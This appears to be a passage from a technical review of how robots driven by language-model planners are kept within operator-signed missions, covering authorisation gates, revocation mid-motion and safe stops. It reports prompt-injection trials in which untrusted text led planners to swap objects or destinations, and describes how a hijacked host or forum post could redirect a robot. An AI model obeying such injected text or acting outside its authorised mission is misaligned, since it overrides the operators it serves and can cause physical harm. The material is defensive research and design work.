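1. Software turns the operator's request into a structured record. It may use a language model for this, but it must ask the operator about any important field that is missing or ambiguous.
2. The operator reviews the record and signs it digitally.
3. The planner proposes an action, which other software converts into a standard form. Each value carries a label for its source, such as the operator, a camera or the model.
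4. The authorisation gate, which is ordinary code, compares the action with the signed record and rejects it if any field doesn't match.
5. A separate safety gate checks whether the action is physically safe.
6. The controller acts only if both gates accept.

For the trip to bay 3, a simplified record might look like this:

```json
{
  "mission_id": "m_204",
  "robot_id": "warehouse_robot_1",
  "issuer": "worker_17",
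  "task": "Take the bin to bay 3",
  "actions": ["navigate", "release"],
  "object": "bin_52",
  "destination": "bay_3",
  "max_speed": 0.8,
  "expires": "2026-12-05T14:30:00Z",
  "nonce": "8c1f07"
}
```

The nonce is a value that the software uses only once, so that nobody can run a finished mission again. The two gates would treat these actions differently:

| Proposed action | Safety gate | Authorisation gate |
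|---|---|---|
| Take `bin_52` to bay 3 by a clear route | Accepts | Accepts |
| Take `bin_52` to bay 4 by a clear route | Accepts | Rejects the destination |
| Take `bin_53` to bay 3 by a clear route | Accepts | Rejects the object |
| Record video on the way | Accepts | Rejects the action |
| Take `bin_52` to bay 3 through an occupied aisle | Rejects | Accepts |

The source labels let the robot use its observations as information without treating them as instructions. The planner may learn from a camera reading that a corridor is closed, but only the operator or a supervisor can change the destination. If station 101 really has closed, the operator signs a new version of the mission, and the software cancels the old one. Riskier actions can require more signatures. For example, driving down a public corridor might require one signature, while entering a restricted area might require two.

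In the attack through the stock server, only the host had both the worker's request and the resulting call, so only the host could compare them. A signed mission also carries the request to the robot's own server, which can then compare the two even if an attacker controls the host. The worker must sign on a device the attacker doesn't control, because a hijacked host could display "bay 3" and submit "bay 4" for signature.

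The record has no field for the person who receives the load. A robot could take the medicine to the right station and hand it to a thief. An engineer could prevent this by adding a condition for releasing the load, such as a scan of a nurse's badge.

### What the proofs assume

The main theorem limits an attacker's chance of getting an unauthorised action past the gate:

$$P(\text{bypass}) \leq P(\text{forged signature}) + P(\text{hash collision}).$$

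A hash is a short fingerprint of the record, and a collision occurs when two different records have the same hash. With modern cryptography, both probabilities are negligible. Other theorems cover reused missions, missions presented to the wrong robot, and attempts by untrusted sources to change a protected field. Another shows that if both gates are correct, every action the robot takes is authorised and safe.

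These proofs don't cover most of the likely failures. They assume that the code comparing an action with the record is correct, that the signing keys are secret, and that the robot's estimate of its position is right. If the robot is in room 103 but its software places it in room 101, the gate can approve a delivery to the wrong room. Protection against reuse also requires a permanent list of finished missions, because restoring an old backup could make a finished mission valid again. If the operator signs the wrong destination, the gate will enforce that destination.

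### How often the planners left their missions

The designers first tested 11 unauthorised actions and 7 legitimate ones, all written by hand. The safety gate alone let through all 11 unauthorised actions, because the designers had chosen ones that satisfied it. The two gates together blocked all 11 and let through all 7 legitimate actions. With only 7 legitimate actions tested, the true rate of false rejections could be as high as about 35%.

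They then ran 240 live trials in which they used text from an untrusted source to try to change one part of a mission. The text came either from fixed templates or from a second model that revised it after reading the planner's reply. The table shows how often each planner proposed an action outside its mission.

| Planner | Fixed templates | Adaptive attack | Rejected by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
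| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 23 of 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 86 of 86 |

AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 of these actions. Like ROSClaw's interception rate, this result is less impressive than it looks, because a trial counted as a deviation only if the planner changed a protected field, and the gate compares those same fields with the record. The gate should therefore reject every such action unless the code has a bug.

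The planners' own behaviour is more informative. With fixed templates, Claude Haiku 4.5 never accepted a new destination but swapped the object in all ten trials that tested this. Qwen2.5 7B complied every time in five of the six categories. Neither model ever used a capability that the mission hadn't granted. Both models are small and neither is among today's strongest, so a planner using a stronger current model may resist better.

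The gate can still accept an unauthorised command if the mission record is incomplete. In an early run, the robot was supposed to return to base only when a trusted reading showed a low battery. Somebody had left that condition out of the record, so the gate accepted an injected command to return. When the designers added the condition and replayed the command, the gate rejected it. On a real site, people would write many such records a day, often in a hurry.

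The live trials also did not test false warnings that keep a robot waiting. Rejecting actions doesn't help against these, since the attacker wants the robot to do nothing. The designers call their results preliminary. They have not yet run the gate in a simulator or with ROS 2, where a robot would replan as conditions change, or done the full-scale comparisons they plan with systems such as RoboGuard.

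### Why a valid access token isn't enough

An OAuth access token identifies the client and, usually, who signed in, but not whose instruction a call follows, so a misled model's call to bay 4 still carries a valid token. SROS2 certificates have the same limit. *AuthGuard-R* proposes using them to protect the identity of the robot's programs, with the mission check as a separate step.

A client's commands are more likely to differ from a person's wishes when many people can address one robot. *AgentRob*, from February 2026, connects an online forum to two Unitree robots, a four-legged Go2 and a humanoid G1. Every 30 seconds, a software agent looks for new posts that mention its robot, for example as `@quadruped`. A language model extracts the command, and a second model carries it out by calling functions such as `act_move`. The agent then replies to the post with a report.

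All eight of AgentRob's MCP tools handle the forum by listing boards, reading and writing posts, and managing accounts. The functions that move the robots belong to separate controllers, so a check on MCP traffic would examine every forum reply but no robot movements. To check the movements, an engineer would have to place the verification layer between the second model and the functions it calls.

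The prototype acts on any post that contains the mention, so anyone who can post can move the robot. Its designers suggest that a production system should accept commands only from certain forum roles. That would help, but an account is weak evidence of who wrote a post, because AgentRob's tools can register new accounts and switch between them. With signed missions, a post could be treated as a suggestion until a named operator approved it.

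Taking back a command is even harder. AgentRob's published procedure marks a thread as handled after reading it once and runs commands one at a time. If someone posts "walk to the door" and then replies "stop" in the same thread, the agent never processes the reply. A "stop" posted in a new thread would have to wait until the robot had finished walking.

### Structured Authority Injection

*Structured Authority Injection* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that lets a supervisor directly correct a planner during a job. It adds MCP tools that only the supervisor's interface can call. The supervisor can send three kinds of override: a constraint, such as giving no more jobs to a robot with a low battery; a priority, such as treating one job as urgent; or a strategy, such as keeping the robots in separate zones.

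The MCP server checks each override against a schema and rejects malformed ones. Software then puts all active overrides at the start of every prompt, with constraints first, then priorities, then strategies. Tran and colleagues chose this position because language models tend to give more weight to early text, while an instruction in the middle of a long conversation loses influence.

Even a misled planner can't edit or delete the supervisor's overrides. The overrides steer the planner, but nothing checks its next action against them. If a supervisor adds the constraint "no deliveries to bay 3" and the planner calls `go_to_bay` for bay 3 anyway, the call goes ahead.

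The group tested nine models in eight simulated scenarios, with and without an override. For the five scenarios where results varied most, the table shows how many models completed more tasks with the override and how many completed fewer.

| Scenario | More tasks | Fewer tasks | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An urgent job appears midway | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| One job is impossible to reach | 4 | 0 | 5 |
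| Robots differ in what they can do | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Robots share a narrow corridor | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Some jobs need three robots at once | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Across all eight scenarios, the override helped in 18 of 71 comparisons, made no difference in 40 and did harm in 13. One further run produced no result because DeepSeek-R1 used up its output limit before assigning any jobs. Model size didn't predict whether a model would benefit. The paper also reports that overrides cut the text a model had to read by up to 38%, but that figure comes from GPT-4o in the corridor scenario, where the model's completion rate fell from 100% to 57%.

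These tests can't show whether typed overrides work better than ordinary messages, because the models without an override received no equivalent instruction. Any gain may come from the extra information alone. Task completion also doesn't measure how often a model disobeyed. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the design assumes a single trusted supervisor and still needs tests on physical robots.

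The typed format could be more useful outside the prompt, because ordinary code can easily apply a constraint that contains a robot's identifier and a forbidden job. If the MCP server sent each override to the verification layer as well as to the model, the model could account for the constraint in its plans, and the layer would block any call that broke it.

### When permission ends during a movement

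Suppose the robot sets off for bay 3 at 0.8 m/s and the worker cancels the trip five seconds later. If the software checks authority only when the call arrives, the robot still drives the remaining 8 m. A command can also lose its authorisation while it waits in a queue, and *OT Actuation Finality* lists a work permit that expires during the wait.

*NavGPT-3* (2026), a navigation system for robots, numbers each permission to move so that the robot doesn't execute queued commands whose permission has ended. The number goes up whenever the system revokes or replaces a permission, and the robot executes a command only if it carries the current number. If a worker cancels a trip under permission 7, commands issued under that number stay invalid even after the robot receives permission 8. When no command is valid, the robot stops.

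But stopping is not always safe. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Withdrawing the robot's authority halfway through could cause the injury the rule was meant to prevent. *ARC-2* therefore separates withdrawing authority from stopping the machine. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 describes three kinds of stop: cutting power at once, slowing down under control before cutting power, and slowing down under control with the power left on. The right choice depends on what the robot is doing, and an emergency stop has to remain available throughout.

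When authority ends, Eide and Holt's procedure first puts the robot into a restricted mode and slows it down. The robot then finishes only enough of the movement to reach a safe intermediate state, such as having the patient back in a supported position. It asks a qualified person to take over and makes a controlled stop if nobody does so in time. Eide and Holt wrote the procedure for a company, Wybe Labs, and have not tested it. They also leave open whether the mechanism that withdraws authority needs a reliability rating under standards such as ISO 13849.

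A robot that has lost its authority still needs permission for these last movements, so somebody has to approve them before the job starts. AuthGuard-R allows for a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or returning to a marked position. For the robots in earlier examples, an engineer might define these exit states:

| When authority ends | Danger of stopping at once | Exit state |
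|---|---|---|
| Driving in an empty aisle | Little | Stop in the aisle |
| Crossing a fire exit | The robot blocks the exit | Clear the exit, then stop |
| Pouring water from a jug | The water keeps flowing | Turn the jug upright, then hold still |
| Carrying medicine | Little | Stop and keep hold of the package |

The last exit state also matters for security. If the robot put its load down at the nearest clear spot whenever it lost authority, a thief could trigger that loss and take the medicine.

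Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, notes that factories may already have suitable exits in frameworks such as PackML, which ISA's *Machine and Unit States* (2015) describes as a common way to control automated machines. Engineers still need to check that those exits cover cases where authority is withdrawn, which can happen when the machine has no fault and nobody is in danger.

### Stopping a loaded excavator

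*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests the withdrawal of authorisation on a simulated 30-tonne excavator. Its design builds on AuthGuard-R by tying each approval to one exact motion. A gateway issues a single-use permit, then checks again that the motion is still authorised just before the machine moves. A monitor repeats this check every 10 ms during the motion.

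The second check before the start mattered in one test, when the operator closed the dumping site half a second after the approval, before the excavator began to move. Gates that didn't look up the current permission let the excavator dump a full load there, while the new gateway made it hold the load until the site reopened. But the permit has to tolerate small movements. In all 52 delayed starts, the joints had drifted slightly since the approval, so a gateway that required their positions to match exactly would have refused every one.

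Heydari Shahna and colleagues then closed the site while the excavator was moving, at ten different moments in each of four digging cases. They compared three responses: carrying on, freezing the target position, and following a planned stop that also curls the bucket back to keep the soil in. The table shows the worst results. The soil figures come from closures during dumping, and the others from closures while the loaded arm was swinging.

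| Response | Soil dumped in the closed site | Peak swing torque, % of limit | Backward swing | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1.23 m³ | – | – | – |
| Freeze | 0.24 m³ | 102 | 24.9° | 6.3 s |
| Planned stop | 0.33 m³ | 74 | 0.05° | 2.1 s |

If the site closed before dumping began, neither way of stopping dropped any soil there. Once dumping had begun, freezing kept slightly more soil in the bucket. But freezing in mid-swing overloaded the drive and threw the arm back by almost 25°, which could injure someone standing beside it. The best way to stop therefore depends on when the stop happens, even within one task.

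The simulation paused, typically for 142 ms, while the software calculated each planned stop. A real machine would keep moving. The warehouse robot would travel about 11 cm in that time, and an excavator's bucket, at the end of a long arm, could travel further. An engineer could shorten the delay by calculating the stops before the movement starts.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing a robot by withdrawing its authority at random points and comparing its behaviour with the approved exit. The engineer should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors. For the warehouse robot, that would mean cancelling trips in open aisles, in doorways and halfway through releasing a bin, with the network both idle and busy.
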